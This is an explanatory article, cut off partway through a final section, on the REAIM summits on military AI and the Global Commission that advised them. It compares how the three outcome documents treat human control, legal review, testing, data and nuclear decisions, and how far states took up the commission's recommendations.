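# The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and the REAIM Summits

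## How the summits and the commission began

The summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) are international meetings on how armed forces should develop and use AI. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023. The next two summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. All three so far have ended with a non-binding text that governments may endorse. At the first summit, the Dutch foreign ministry launched a body of outside experts, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The commission published its main report in September 2025 and then closed.

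Few governments had a worked-out position on military AI when the summits began. Nakamitsu (2025), the UN's disarmament chief, recalled in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* that in 2023 the topic of AI was "still relatively new to many States".

### Beyond autonomous weapons

Until then, diplomats had mostly discussed autonomous weapon systems. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes these as weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Since 2017, a UN group of governmental experts has led the talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of arms.

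Much military AI falls outside that description. Software may sift intelligence, plan supplies, defend networks against cyberattack or recommend targets to a commander. Software that recommends targets is a decision-support system. It is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still makes the decision, but it may have shaped nearly everything that person knows about the target. Bruun and colleagues report that when the UN secretary-general asked states in 2025 for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, many respondents saw the greatest risks in AI that supports decisions on the use of force and other combat functions. One worry was that such AI would shorten the time available for targeting decisions.

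The Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence set the scope of the first summit in a letter to parliament, the Government of the Netherlands' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022). (Several later letters share this title, "International Security Strategy", because it is the name of the parliamentary file.) The conference would deal with AI in military operations, meaning the use of force and the preparation and decisions that lead up to it. It would also consider the whole life cycle of a system, from research and education to its place in the armed forces. Upkeep and logistics were borderline under that definition. By December 2025, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), the ministers listed equipment maintenance alongside intelligence and decision support.

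### Why the Dutch and the South Koreans wanted another forum

The idea goes back to a motion in the Dutch parliament in April 2019. AI was chosen as the subject when the motion was carried out. According to an internal memo from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), officials saw AI as the key topic in any discussion of new military technology.

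The existing UN group did not suit the purpose, partly because its mandate covers only autonomous weapons. It had also stalled, since it decides by consensus and a single state can block it. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* recounts how the group had agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019 without coming much closer to a ban. Dutch ministers also wanted broader participation. They argued in January 2023, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), that companies, universities and campaign groups had to take part along with governments because most AI development happens in the civilian sector. The same letter set out two aims: to show why armed forces need AI and to start on shared safeguards against its risks. A defence ministry can co-host a conference with those aims more easily than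 one about prohibition.

The Dutch denied that they were setting up a rival forum. In its call for session proposals, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) left concerns about autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora", and after the summit the ministers told parliament that REAIM offered no alternative platform for formal decisions on them. The Netherlands had its own reason to mean this, since a Dutch diplomat has chaired the UN group's work from 2024 to 2026. Just Security noted that the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the commitments made in The Hague weak. Just Security also considered it an open question whether states seeking a ban would see the new forum as a help or a threat to their goal.

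South Korea agreed to co-host after the Dutch approached it. Its foreign minister, Park Jin, used the first summit to call for responsibility in the military use of AI, and his country offered to host the next one, according to *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* (Kang, 2023). South Korea's stated aims for the second summit were close to the Dutch ones: a "balanced understanding" of how AI affects international security, practical ways to apply it responsibly, and a discussion of future rules that included more than governments. South Korea also cared about its standing. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the event alongside that May's civilian AI Seoul Summit as part of the country's leadership on AI norms. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from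 the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, describes REAIM as an initiative of middle powers, which seems right because neither Washington nor Beijing started it.

### The three summits

The attendance figures below are the hosts' own. They come from the Dutch ministers' June 2023 report to parliament, also filed as *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023); a notice South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) issued on the opening day in Seoul; and *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

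| | The Hague | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15–16 February 2023 | 9–10 September 2024 | 4–5 February 2026 |
| Host | Netherlands | South Korea | Spain |
| Partners | South Korea (co-host) | Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, United Kingdom (co-hosts) | Netherlands, South Korea (as earlier hosts) |
| People | about 2,000 participants | more than 2,000 registered | more than 1,500 registered |
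| Governments | 80 country delegations | more than 90 countries | more than 80 delegations, including international organisations |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because some people who register do not attend and the Spanish count of delegations includes international organisations as well as states. RSIS counts only states and puts the number at A Coruña at 85. On either count, government participation stayed at about the level of the first summit, while the number of other participants fell. Russia did not attend the summit in The Hague because the organisers had not invited it.

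In each host country, the foreign and defence ministries organised the summit together. The organisers first planned the third summit for the second half of 2025 (September, according to Bruun and colleagues), but it took place later. The Netherlands and South Korea stayed on to help Spain, in what the Dutch ministers called a "troika" of past and present hosts.

A REAIM summit combines two events, the larger of which is open to people from outside government. In The Hague, this larger event consisted of plenary panels and, by the ministers' count, more than 45 smaller sessions, most of them run by outside organisations, on subjects from drone swarms to AI in nuclear command. Universities held an academic forum, master's students played a simulation of military AI, and firms demonstrated their systems in a "Responsible Innovation Hub". The Seoul summit followed the same format. In *Opening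 Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024), South Korea's foreign minister thanked 62 organisations for 47 such sessions. Korean companies exhibited in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel, where, the ministry wrote, they could promote their products.

The smaller event is for governments. On the second day in The Hague, delegates from 80 states, many of them ministers, met behind closed doors. In Seoul, also on the second day, the foreign minister chaired a ministerial roundtable of more than 90 states immediately before the closing session.

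At that closing, the host presents the outcome document, which is meant to record what participating governments can support. Little of its wording can depend on the panels of the previous two days, because preparation starts long before the summit. By July 2022, seven months before the first summit, the Dutch had begun talks with 17 countries about possible political results. They later told parliament that the document was based on consultations with states from every region and also reflected conversations with companies, academics and civil society. Before the A Coruña summit, Spain held regional consultations in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi.

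An endorsement is a government's public statement that it supports the outcome document. It creates no legal duty, so its significance is a matter of political interpretation. RSIS treats it as an indicator of how willing states are to accept limits on military AI. Governments can attend a summit without endorsing its document, as India, Brazil and South Africa did in The Hague. They can also endorse after the summit, which is why the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opens with "As of today".

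### The commission

On 16 February 2023, closing the first summit, the Dutch foreign minister asked his audience to think about the structure of a global commission "that we aim to launch" (Hoekstra, 2023). The commission was still only a plan, although later accounts give the launch date as if a working body had existed from that day. In June the Dutch government was still settling the commission's membership and assignment with South Korea. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, was asked to lead it only in early 2024, and the members first met that July, about seventeen months after the announcement.

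In an April 2023 memo, the foreign ministry said the commission would advise on the most effective regulation of military AI. The mandate printed in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) is milder. The commission was to promote mutual awareness and understanding among the communities working on the subject, and to offer concrete recommendations to states, militaries and industry. Its secretariat, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, says the report was to address what responsible military AI means, what to take into account at each stage of a system's life cycle, and which governance mechanisms could make responsible practice possible. HCSS took on the secretariat at the foreign ministry's request and staffed it with three people. It gives the commission's initial term as two years and says the work concluded in September 2025.

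Yun led 17 commissioners. The Dutch ministers had promised leading figures from politics, policy, academia, business and civil society, but most of the members in HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* held university or research posts. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The exceptions included a brigadier general from Singapore's defence ministry and a member from Ghana's data protection commission. An expert advisory group of 31 wrote policy notes and commented on drafts, but only the chair and commissioners are responsible for the report.

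The commission held five meetings, each in a different region:

- Washington, in July 2024, at the time of the NATO summit there
- Seoul, on 11 September 2024, the day after the second REAIM summit ended
- Stellenbosch, South Africa, on 12–14 November 2024
- Abu Dhabi, in May 2025
- The Hague, on 24–25 June 2025, during another NATO summit

The commission had met once when governments endorsed the Seoul document. It had finished its work before the delayed summit in A Coruña opened, but commissioners went there to present the report.

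The commission's funding is only partly documented. Britain's foreign office paid for the experts' policy notes and let the experts choose the topics, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*. The commission's report names eight institutions that supported or took part in its meetings and other activities, but doesn't give amounts. In January 2025, eight months before the commission closed, RSIS (2025) published a proposal for countries endorsing the Seoul document to fund a wider mandate for the commission, so that it could support working groups on implementing the document.

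### Who created it

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), that year's outcome document, does not mention a commission in any of its 25 numbered paragraphs. The closest it comes is a general welcome for initiatives by states, academics and others. The Hindu's *Over 60 nations agree to a joint call to action* wrongly reported that the signatories "have agreed to establish a global commission on AI", and the mistake has spread widely.

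The newspaper's error probably came from the Dutch government's press announcement, which reported the Call first and then, under a separate heading, said that a commission "is to be established", without naming who would establish it. The newspaper describes the commission's tasks in almost the same words but attributes its creation to the signatories. Bruun and two colleagues come close to the same error when they call the commission a body "tasked by the 2023 REAIM Summit", even though one of them, Vincent Boulanin, sat in its expert group. The Dutch foreign ministry's memo is clearer, listing the Call and the commission as separate results of the summit.

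One government created the commission, in consultation with a second, and this affects how much weight its advice carries. Had some sixty governments created it, they would have owed its recommendations at least a formal answer, but the other endorsers of the Call promised it nothing. South Korea's foreign minister described its role as advisory when he closed the Seoul summit, saying he looked forward to the commission's return the following year "with their recommendations" (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The commission did not negotiate the outcome documents, which is done by governments, or run the summits, which is done by the host's ministries, and its report binds no state.

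However, those governments had some involvement in the commission's work. GC REAIM thanks ministries from the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom, the six countries that have hosted or co-hosted a summit, for commenting on its report. They sent their comments either during a search for weak points in February and March 2025 or in a final round that summer.

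## What the three summit documents say

Each of the three outcome documents is a short list of numbered paragraphs, which it invites governments, companies, researchers and others to support or act on.

### How each text is built

The Call to Action, which the Government of the Netherlands published in 2023, has 25 paragraphs. The first 16 mostly describe the situation, and the last nine come under the heading "Our call to action". Seven paragraphs begin with "We recognise". Endorsers recognise, for example, that they cannot fully foresee what AI will do in military use (paragraph 3), and that adopting it late may put an army at a disadvantage while adopting it too early may cause harm (paragraph 8). The last nine paragraphs invite states to write national strategies, researchers to study the subject and companies to share good practice. The firmest promises are that endorsers "will work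 to ensure" that people remain responsible for decisions (paragraph 6) and that they will continue the global dialogue (paragraph 17).

Human rights experts and academics immediately complained that the Call did not address weapons that could kill with no human intervention, or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, according to iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. The complaint about escalation is a little harsh, because the preamble lists it among worldwide concerns, though no numbered paragraph proposes anything to prevent it. The complaint about weapons is accurate, and the later texts also leave such weapons to the UN's expert group. The Blueprint names "AI-enabled weapons" as deserving attention (4), and both it and Pathways mention the expert group (19 and 3), but neither contains a rule on weapons that choose their own targets.

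The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul, has 20 paragraphs in three parts: the effect of AI on international peace and security (paragraphs 1–6), how to put responsible AI into practice (7–12) and future governance (13–20). Each paragraph opens with a verb, usually a mild one such as "recognize" or "stress". Three open with "commit", and they commit endorsers to further discussion (10), cooperation on capacity-building (16) and continued dialogue (20).

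Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reports a more generous view from Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, who said that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that governments were now "getting more towards action", including by laying out what kind of risk assessments to make. The Blueprint calls for risks to be assessed but doesn't describe how. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) describes the Blueprint's principles as the "lowest common denominator" of agreement. Harjani's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) makes the most practical objection, which is that the Blueprint gave no guidance on implementation, set up no institution to help with it and committed no resources. Many states would need that help, since few have the staff to do what the text recommends.

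The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Pathways to Action* is the longest of the three, with 28 paragraphs. The first seven lead up to the invitation, and the rest give recommendations on law and general practice (8–12), national practice (13–21), international practice (22–24) and work with industry, academia and civil society (25–28). A Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), refers to "20 principles", but 21 numbered paragraphs follow the invitation.

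Pathways also often uses verbs such as "conduct", "maintain" or "identify and adopt" where the Blueprint uses "acknowledge" and "emphasize". Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) calls Pathways more prescriptive than the Blueprint, which is right for national practice. Pathways answers half of Harjani's objection, because a defence ministry could now draw up a work plan from the text. The other half remains unanswered, because paragraph 24 recommends regional centres of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs for developing countries without mentioning who would pay for them.

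### Five issues across the three texts

The numbers in the table are paragraph numbers.

| | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility and control | 6: people remain responsible for decisions; 12: human oversight | 9(c): responsibility can never pass to machines; 9(e): human judgement and control over the use of force | 10: states and individuals answer for acts and omissions; 12: software supports human judgement; 20: clear chains of command |
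| Nuclear weapons | nothing | 5: human control and involvement | nothing |
| Legal review | nothing | 11: encourage the development of procedures | 16: conduct reviews; 23(a): share methods |
| Testing and training | 8: too little testing may cause harm; 13: users should understand the systems | 9(f): users can explain and trace outputs; 10: discuss testing and training | 13: training before operational use; 15: testing as part of procurement |
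| Data | 10: lawful handling and good quality from the design phase | 17: further discussion of data governance | 17: protection against theft and tampering |

The wording on responsibility became more exact with each document. Under the Call, endorsers work to ensure that humans remain accountable. The Blueprint adds that accountability can never be transferred to a machine, and Pathways specifies that both states and individuals are accountable for their actions and failures to act.

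The wording on human control changed from one document to the next. The Call refers only to "human oversight", "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Courthouse News read this as a caveat that lets oversight shrink when time is short. It could equally be a warning against relying on a hurried operator, and the text doesn't settle which. The Blueprint is stronger and refers to "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". Pathways has no such clause. It uses the word "control" only in "loss of control" and "command and control", and the degree of human involvement "should be appropriate" given the context, the system's technical characteristics, the operator's training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits.

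Spain, the summit's host, had wanted more than this. Before the summit, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that AI must develop in a way that always keeps human responsibility and control, especially in decisions on the use of force. On another page, the ministry credited the Blueprint with ensuring "meaningful human control". The Blueprint does not use that phrase, which is associated with campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

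Only one of the three documents, the Blueprint, mentions nuclear weapons. Its paragraph 5 calls it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the clause beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis that leaders rely on. RSIS finds the clause's absence from Pathways unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states want no conditions on their arsenals. It notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

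That explanation fits a binding rule better than a nonbinding clause like this one. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had voluntarily used the same phrase, "human control and involvement", in a 2022 working paper, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). In November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the American and Chinese presidents publicly agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers would therefore have conceded nothing new by repeating the clause in 2026.

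The documents show the steadiest progress on legal review, in which a state checks that using a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful before it does so. The Call does not mention legal review, the Blueprint encourages states to develop procedures for it, and Pathways tells them to conduct it. For many states this is already a duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Harjani explains that the duty has had limited effect because few countries can carry out such reviews, the protocol prescribes no method, and AI is a general-purpose technology that is much harder to examine than a missile. Paragraph 23(a) of Pathways could help by encouraging states to share their review methods, though only "where consistent with national security".

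The provisions on testing also grow stronger from one document to the next. The Call mentions testing in a warning about premature adoption, and the only remedy it offers is to exchange lessons learned. The Blueprint lists rigorous test protocols, continuous monitoring and comprehensive training programmes, but the sentence commits endorsers only to "further discussions" of them. Pathways asks states to write testing requirements into their doctrine and procurement, and to tie each system to the "defined use cases" for which they have tested it. An army that followed this would have to retest a system before using it for a new task. Just Security welcomed the Pathways paragraph partly because a panel at the same summit had recommended much faster procurement, and armed forces check during procurement that a system is fit for service.

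Training also became more concrete, with a familiarisation phase before operational use that includes people in the chain of command. But Pathways requires less of individual users in one respect. In 2026 relevant personnel need to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, whereas in 2024 they were supposed to be able to explain and trace its outputs.

The Call, the earliest of the three texts, is in some ways the strongest on data. It affirms that states should collect, use, share and delete data lawfully, and that safeguards for data protection and quality should exist from the early design phase, including for training data. The Blueprint, a year and a half later, only acknowledges a need for more discussion of such safeguards. Pathways is firm again, but on the narrower matter of keeping data secure, including against "poisoning", in which an adversary plants false examples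 so that a system learns the wrong thing. Its data paragraph no longer covers lawful collection or data quality, which leaves only the general clauses on compliance with international law and on unintended bias.

### What Pathways added

Paragraph 18 recommends audit trails, which are records that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did and who acted on it. It also recommends mechanisms for reporting incidents but doesn't specify who should receive the reports, so a state could comply while keeping them inside its defence ministry. Paragraph 20 suggests that states "consider" digital forensics and clear processes for reviews and investigations after an operation. Paragraph 21 encourages each state to appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate across government and deal with other countries.

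The Blueprint had mentioned confidence-building measures, the steps by which states reassure one another about what their forces are doing, and Pathways gives examples. States could exchange information on their policies and oversight, hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, arrange visits to facilities, and consider crisis-communication arrangements for when an AI system's behaviour might lead to escalation (23). These measures would all be taken "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate".

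Paragraph 11 is the first passage in any of the texts to mention artificial general intelligence, commonly understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. The passage is about assurance, which means establishing that a system is reliable and secure, and it raises the concern that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them. The text says states should anticipate this but sets out no specific measure for doing so, such as a threshold for halting deployment.

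Pathways goes further on industry than the earlier summit documents. Paragraph 28 calls on future hosts to strengthen links with companies so that the two sides can "jointly" turn principles into guidance. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) argues that governments need the technical knowledge of firms that develop military AI, but that such arrangements may give those firms undue influence over the rules, even when states formally keep every decision. Pathways calls REAIM "State-led" (2) but includes no other safeguard against such influence.

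### A targeting system under each text

Suppose an army is about to field a decision-support system that combines drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images, and gives a commander a ranked list of proposed targets. Just Security describes Israel's use of such systems in Gaza to identify and track targets faster, and cites a UN special rapporteur's finding that human oversight was limited.

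If the government had endorsed only the Call, it would be expected to keep people accountable for each strike and to provide some human oversight. The operators should understand the system's limits, including possible bias in its data, and the army should have obtained and used that data lawfully. The government would decide for itself how much testing is enough, whether to hold a legal review, and how long a commander should spend on each proposal.

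Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint lists this kind of software, decision-support systems for combat operations, among the uses that deserve particular policy attention. Under the Blueprint, the army should have safeguards against malfunction and bias, operators who can explain why the system proposed a given target, and appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force. The government can decide what is "appropriate". Paragraph 10 commits it only to discuss testing, so it could also field the system before testing it thoroughly and still keep that commitment.

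Pathways would give the army much more to do:

- Before fielding the system, it should involve relevant personnel in development, test the system for a defined use, train operators and commanders, and consider a risk assessment. A system tested on armoured vehicles in open country would need new tests before it proposed individual people in a city.
- During operations, it should keep records, maintain a clear chain of command and update any risk assessment as conditions change.
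- Afterwards, it should have a way to report incidents and learn from them, and should consider a process for investigating strikes.

The legal review in paragraph 16 covers "weapons, means, and methods of warfare" enabled by AI, and a government could argue that software which only recommends targets is none of these. Paragraph 12 does apply to such software, which it says should "support, not replace" human judgement. According to the Spanish Ministry of Defence (2026), three Spanish military speakers at the summit likewise said that an AI recommendation is not a binding order. But a commander who is free to reject every proposal can still approve nearly all of them within seconds. Pathways lists fatigue and training as things to consider, but sets no minimum time for approval, maximum error rate or limit on the number of targets per day. An army could follow every recommendation in it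 and still approve nearly every target within seconds.

### Why nobody can enforce the texts

The word "shall", which treaties typically use to state obligations, appears in none of the three documents. "Must" appears twice, both times in the Blueprint (7 and 9(b)), where it refers to compliance with law, so the duty comes from the law and not from the summit. Everything else is worded with "invite", often followed by another soft verb. A government that endorses paragraph 11 of the Blueprint accepts an invitation to encourage the development of review procedures, which it could do in good faith for years without reviewing anything.

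Pathways usually adds a qualifier when it uses a stronger verb. It says states should certify systems "where appropriate" and share information "where consistent with national security". Each state judges for itself what is appropriate. The texts set no deadlines and create no body to receive reports or hear complaints, and a government that ignores them faces no penalty.

Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, made this objection in 2023. She told Courthouse News that the Call had no enforcement mechanism and added language that obscured the way to a binding agreement. She also worried, according to iTnews Asia, that states could develop whatever they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". The Blueprint partly answered this by listing what responsible use involves (9), though it acknowledges that the list is incomplete. Stop Killer Robots (2026) repeated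 the main objection before the A Coruña summit, arguing that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough when military AI was already harming people in Gaza and Ukraine.

Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, doubted that a treaty would work better. She told Courthouse News that treaties are hard to update and that civilian and military AI are hard to separate. The article's example is a Japanese pastry-sorting system that developers adapted within a few years to identify cancer cells.

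The summit hosts argue that norms have to develop in stages. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, called the first conference "only the starting point of a long process" and said that AI was much more about risk management than traditional arms control. His South Korean counterpart, Cho (2024), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, presented the Blueprint as a foundation to be followed by concrete measures. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its press invitation for the third summit, said it was time for "concrete, practical and realistic" steps. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Carnegie Council that if the process moves too fast, many countries may not want to engage.

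The texts partly bear out what the hosts said would happen. The first document did not mention legal review, the second encouraged it, and the third, three years after the first, plainly instructs that it be done. The language on testing strengthened nearly as much. But the nuclear clause, control over the use of force and the lawful collection of data each appeared in an earlier document and are missing from the latest. Pathways says that it builds on its predecessors, so it does not formally withdraw anything. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn suggest reading the outcome documents as a guide to what countries consider the critical concerns for the coming year, which would make the omissions significant.

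The intended outcome of the steps is also unclear. In November 2026, SIPRI reported that states had not yet agreed, in REAIM or at the UN, on what policy outcomes they want. They are due to discuss this in Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

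## What the commission contributed and what states took up

The commission most clearly influenced Pathways to Action, the document from the 2026 summit. Pathways cites the commission's report, uses its central phrase and follows some of its detailed guidance closely, but leaves out its most ambitious proposals. It is harder to establish how much of the overlap the commission caused, because the Spanish hosts also got similar ideas from other sources.

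### Taking part in the summits

Commissioners and their expert advisers took part in more than half of the 47 breakout sessions at the Seoul summit, according to the secretariat's recap (HCSS, 2024). The commission organised three of these sessions, on the security risks of weaponised AI, on AI and international law, and on the future of governance. Three commissioners spoke in plenary sessions. Others led the discussion at each table of a working lunch for heads of delegation, who could commit their governments to the Blueprint.

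By then it was late to change the text. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that a few states had commented on a draft in online consultations before the summit, while a few others first saw the text when they arrived.

The commission later claimed a larger role. Its 2025 response to the UN Secretary-General's request for views on military AI, *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, credits it with "contributing to the production of" the Blueprint but gives no example. In the same text, the commission explained that it had no concrete proposals to offer yet because its members were still discussing them. It can hardly have had an agreed position to contribute to the Blueprint the previous September, when it had met only once, though individual members may have given useful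 advice. According to Afina, South Korea based the Blueprint on views that states had expressed in five regional consultations in the first half of 2024.

Five commissioners presented the commission's finished report at A Coruña. HCSS (2026) describes this as a plenary session, but the official programme (REAIM, 2026) lists it next to sessions on transparency and on international law, just before the first evening's reception. Delegates therefore probably had to choose between the sessions.

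The day before the summit, HCSS and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop on the RACI matrix, a chart that shows who is responsible for each task, who is accountable, and who must be consulted or informed. Participants discussed how to apply the chart to each stage of a military AI system's life, to find the points where responsibility passes from one group to another and oversight may lapse.

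The commission also held a closed roundtable on cooperation between defence institutions and scientific centres. HCSS names seven participating states: France, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia. All seven endorsed Pathways, so the commission had a sympathetic audience. The hosts clearly wanted its members there, but none of these events is evidence that the commission led anyone to change the text of the outcome document.

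### Ministries and the draft report

The commission's dealings with governments while it was writing its report are better evidence, because they show how its ideas could have reached the people who drafted Pathways. The second of the two comment rounds on the report came late, in July and August 2025. According to HCSS (2025), the secretariat was already finalising the text in June.

GC REAIM thanks ten ministries: the foreign and defence ministries of the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom, and the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore. The International Committee of the Red Cross and a researcher at SIPRI also commented.

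Both Spanish ministries that organised the third summit had therefore commented on the commission's work months before they had to produce an outcome document. The summit's delay also gave Spain more than four months with the final report, which came out on 24 September 2025. If Spain had held the summit that September as planned, the report would have appeared too late or only just in time.

The ministries could also have influenced the commission. A government that disliked a recommendation could argue for softening it before publication. The report lists who commented, but not in which round, what they asked for or what the commission changed in response.

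### What the commission recommended

The report's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, and the armed forces that use it should organise themselves for the same purpose. The practical argument is that soldiers may have little ability to correct flaws in a finished system, so somebody has to find them earlier.

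The report describes several ways of doing this. Designers can confine a system to limits set in advance, much as aviation safety mechanisms do. They can give operators signals that a recommendation may be wrong, which gives them grounds to question or override it. They can also have the system flag decisions in which no option is clearly better and leave them to a person.

The commission set out three guiding principles:

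- Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles, so as to preserve human life and peace.
- Design, development and testing must follow a structured process throughout the life cycle, and ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions must remain with human operators.
- Institutions must help the people involved to make informed decisions, through continuous training and through designs that make systems easier to understand and oversee.

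It then made five core recommendations:

1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law, which includes spelling out which uses would be unlawful.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility across the life cycle, backed by training and rigorous testing.
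4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society. A yearly REAIM meeting could be the start, and the dialogue could later move to an existing secretariat or the UN.
5. Develop a centralised network of experts, coordinated by a hub, to spread knowledge and help states build their capacity.

The nuclear recommendation is inconsistent. Its heading calls for something legally binding, but the explanation below it would accept "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A later government can normally drop a national policy declaration. According to the report, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all already made some commitment of this kind, so the looser reading would require little more of them. Nakamitsu and the commissioner Michael Horowitz preferred the stricter reading when they promoted the report at GC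 REAIM's event at the UN in October 2025, where both spoke of a legally binding instrument.

The recommendation is also narrower than the Blueprint's nuclear clause. It covers only the decision to authorise use, whereas the Blueprint also covered actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. In its submission to the Secretary-General, GC REAIM reported that some commissioners and experts saw AI in nuclear command, control and communications as a red line.

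### Comparing the recommendations with Pathways

The Blueprint mentions the commission once, in paragraph 19, where endorsers acknowledge its establishment in a list that also includes the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons and an American-led political declaration on military AI. This mention does not show that the commission influenced the Blueprint's content, since the commission had not yet published any recommendations.

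In paragraph 4 of Pathways, endorsers "take note" of the commission's report and its recommendations, particularly its emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance, and oversight and accountability. In UN usage, taking note of a document signals neither approval nor disapproval. Paragraph 9 is a firmer sign of acceptance because it uses the report's title, inviting governments and others to develop and promote a "responsible by design" approach from the earliest planning to decommissioning.

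The table compares the five core recommendations with the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of Pathways. The numbers are paragraph numbers.

| Core recommendation | Nearest passages in Pathways | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethics and international law | 8, 9, 10 | Taken up, but without identifying unlawful uses |
| 2. Human control of nuclear decisions | none | Left out |
| 3. National policies on human responsibility | 12–21 | Mostly taken up, as voluntary measures |
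| 4. Permanent dialogue | 23(b): dialogue between regions; 28: future REAIM hosts | Left out |
| 5. Central expert network | 24: regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs, contact directories | Partly taken up, without the central hub |

RSIS was slightly more critical in February 2026, finding that Pathways reflected all three guiding principles but only the first and third of the five core recommendations. It counted the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network as missing, and suggested that states were wary of new multilateral bodies because of the cost of sustaining them.

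That verdict is too harsh on the expert network. Paragraph 24 has the same purpose as the commission's proposal, to share knowledge so that states with less expertise can catch up, and it names some ways of doing so. But it does not provide for central coordination, so a government could follow it by opening a regional centre that works largely alone. The commission wanted its network to maintain international collections of good practice and of AI incidents, and to run a cycle in which states assess their own readiness and have others review the result.

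The paragraph is also at least as close to an idea from the regional consultations. Afina lists a network of centres of excellence, research centres and universities "with regional hubs" among the participants' recommendations. The commission may therefore have had little influence on even the partial match.

RSIS is right about the permanent dialogue. Paragraph 28 addresses "upcoming REAIM hosts", which implies more summits, but it sets no timetable and creates no lasting forum. The summit ended without naming a next host, though Nairobi is now due to hold the fourth summit in April 2027. Pathways even lacks a commitment to continue the dialogue, which both earlier documents contained.

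The consultations suggest a reason besides cost. Afina reports that a significant number of states, in several regions, doubted that a forum for governments to deliberate could last outside the UN. Many preferred the UN, where the rules of procedure are clear. The commission had allowed for a move there, and the Secretary-General had recommended something similar in his 2025 report. A 2025 UN resolution sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea then called for a three-day informal exchange on military AI in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. A dialogue may therefore be taking shape at the UN even though Pathways doesn't establish one.

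RSIS attributes the omission of the nuclear clause to nuclear-armed states, but Afina's findings suggest that Spain could also have met resistance from opponents of nuclear weapons if it had kept the clause. A number of Latin American and Caribbean states, which have long campaigned against nuclear weapons, objected to the clause in the Blueprint because they feared it could legitimise the weapons' existence. They met for their consultation on 8–9 December 2025, two months before the summit. Participants from other regions considered AI and nuclear weapons a "low hanging fruit" on which REAIM could do more.

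### Closer matches in the detailed guidance

RSIS compared Pathways only with the commission's principles and core recommendations, but some of the closest matches are in the detailed guidance that follows them in the commission's report.

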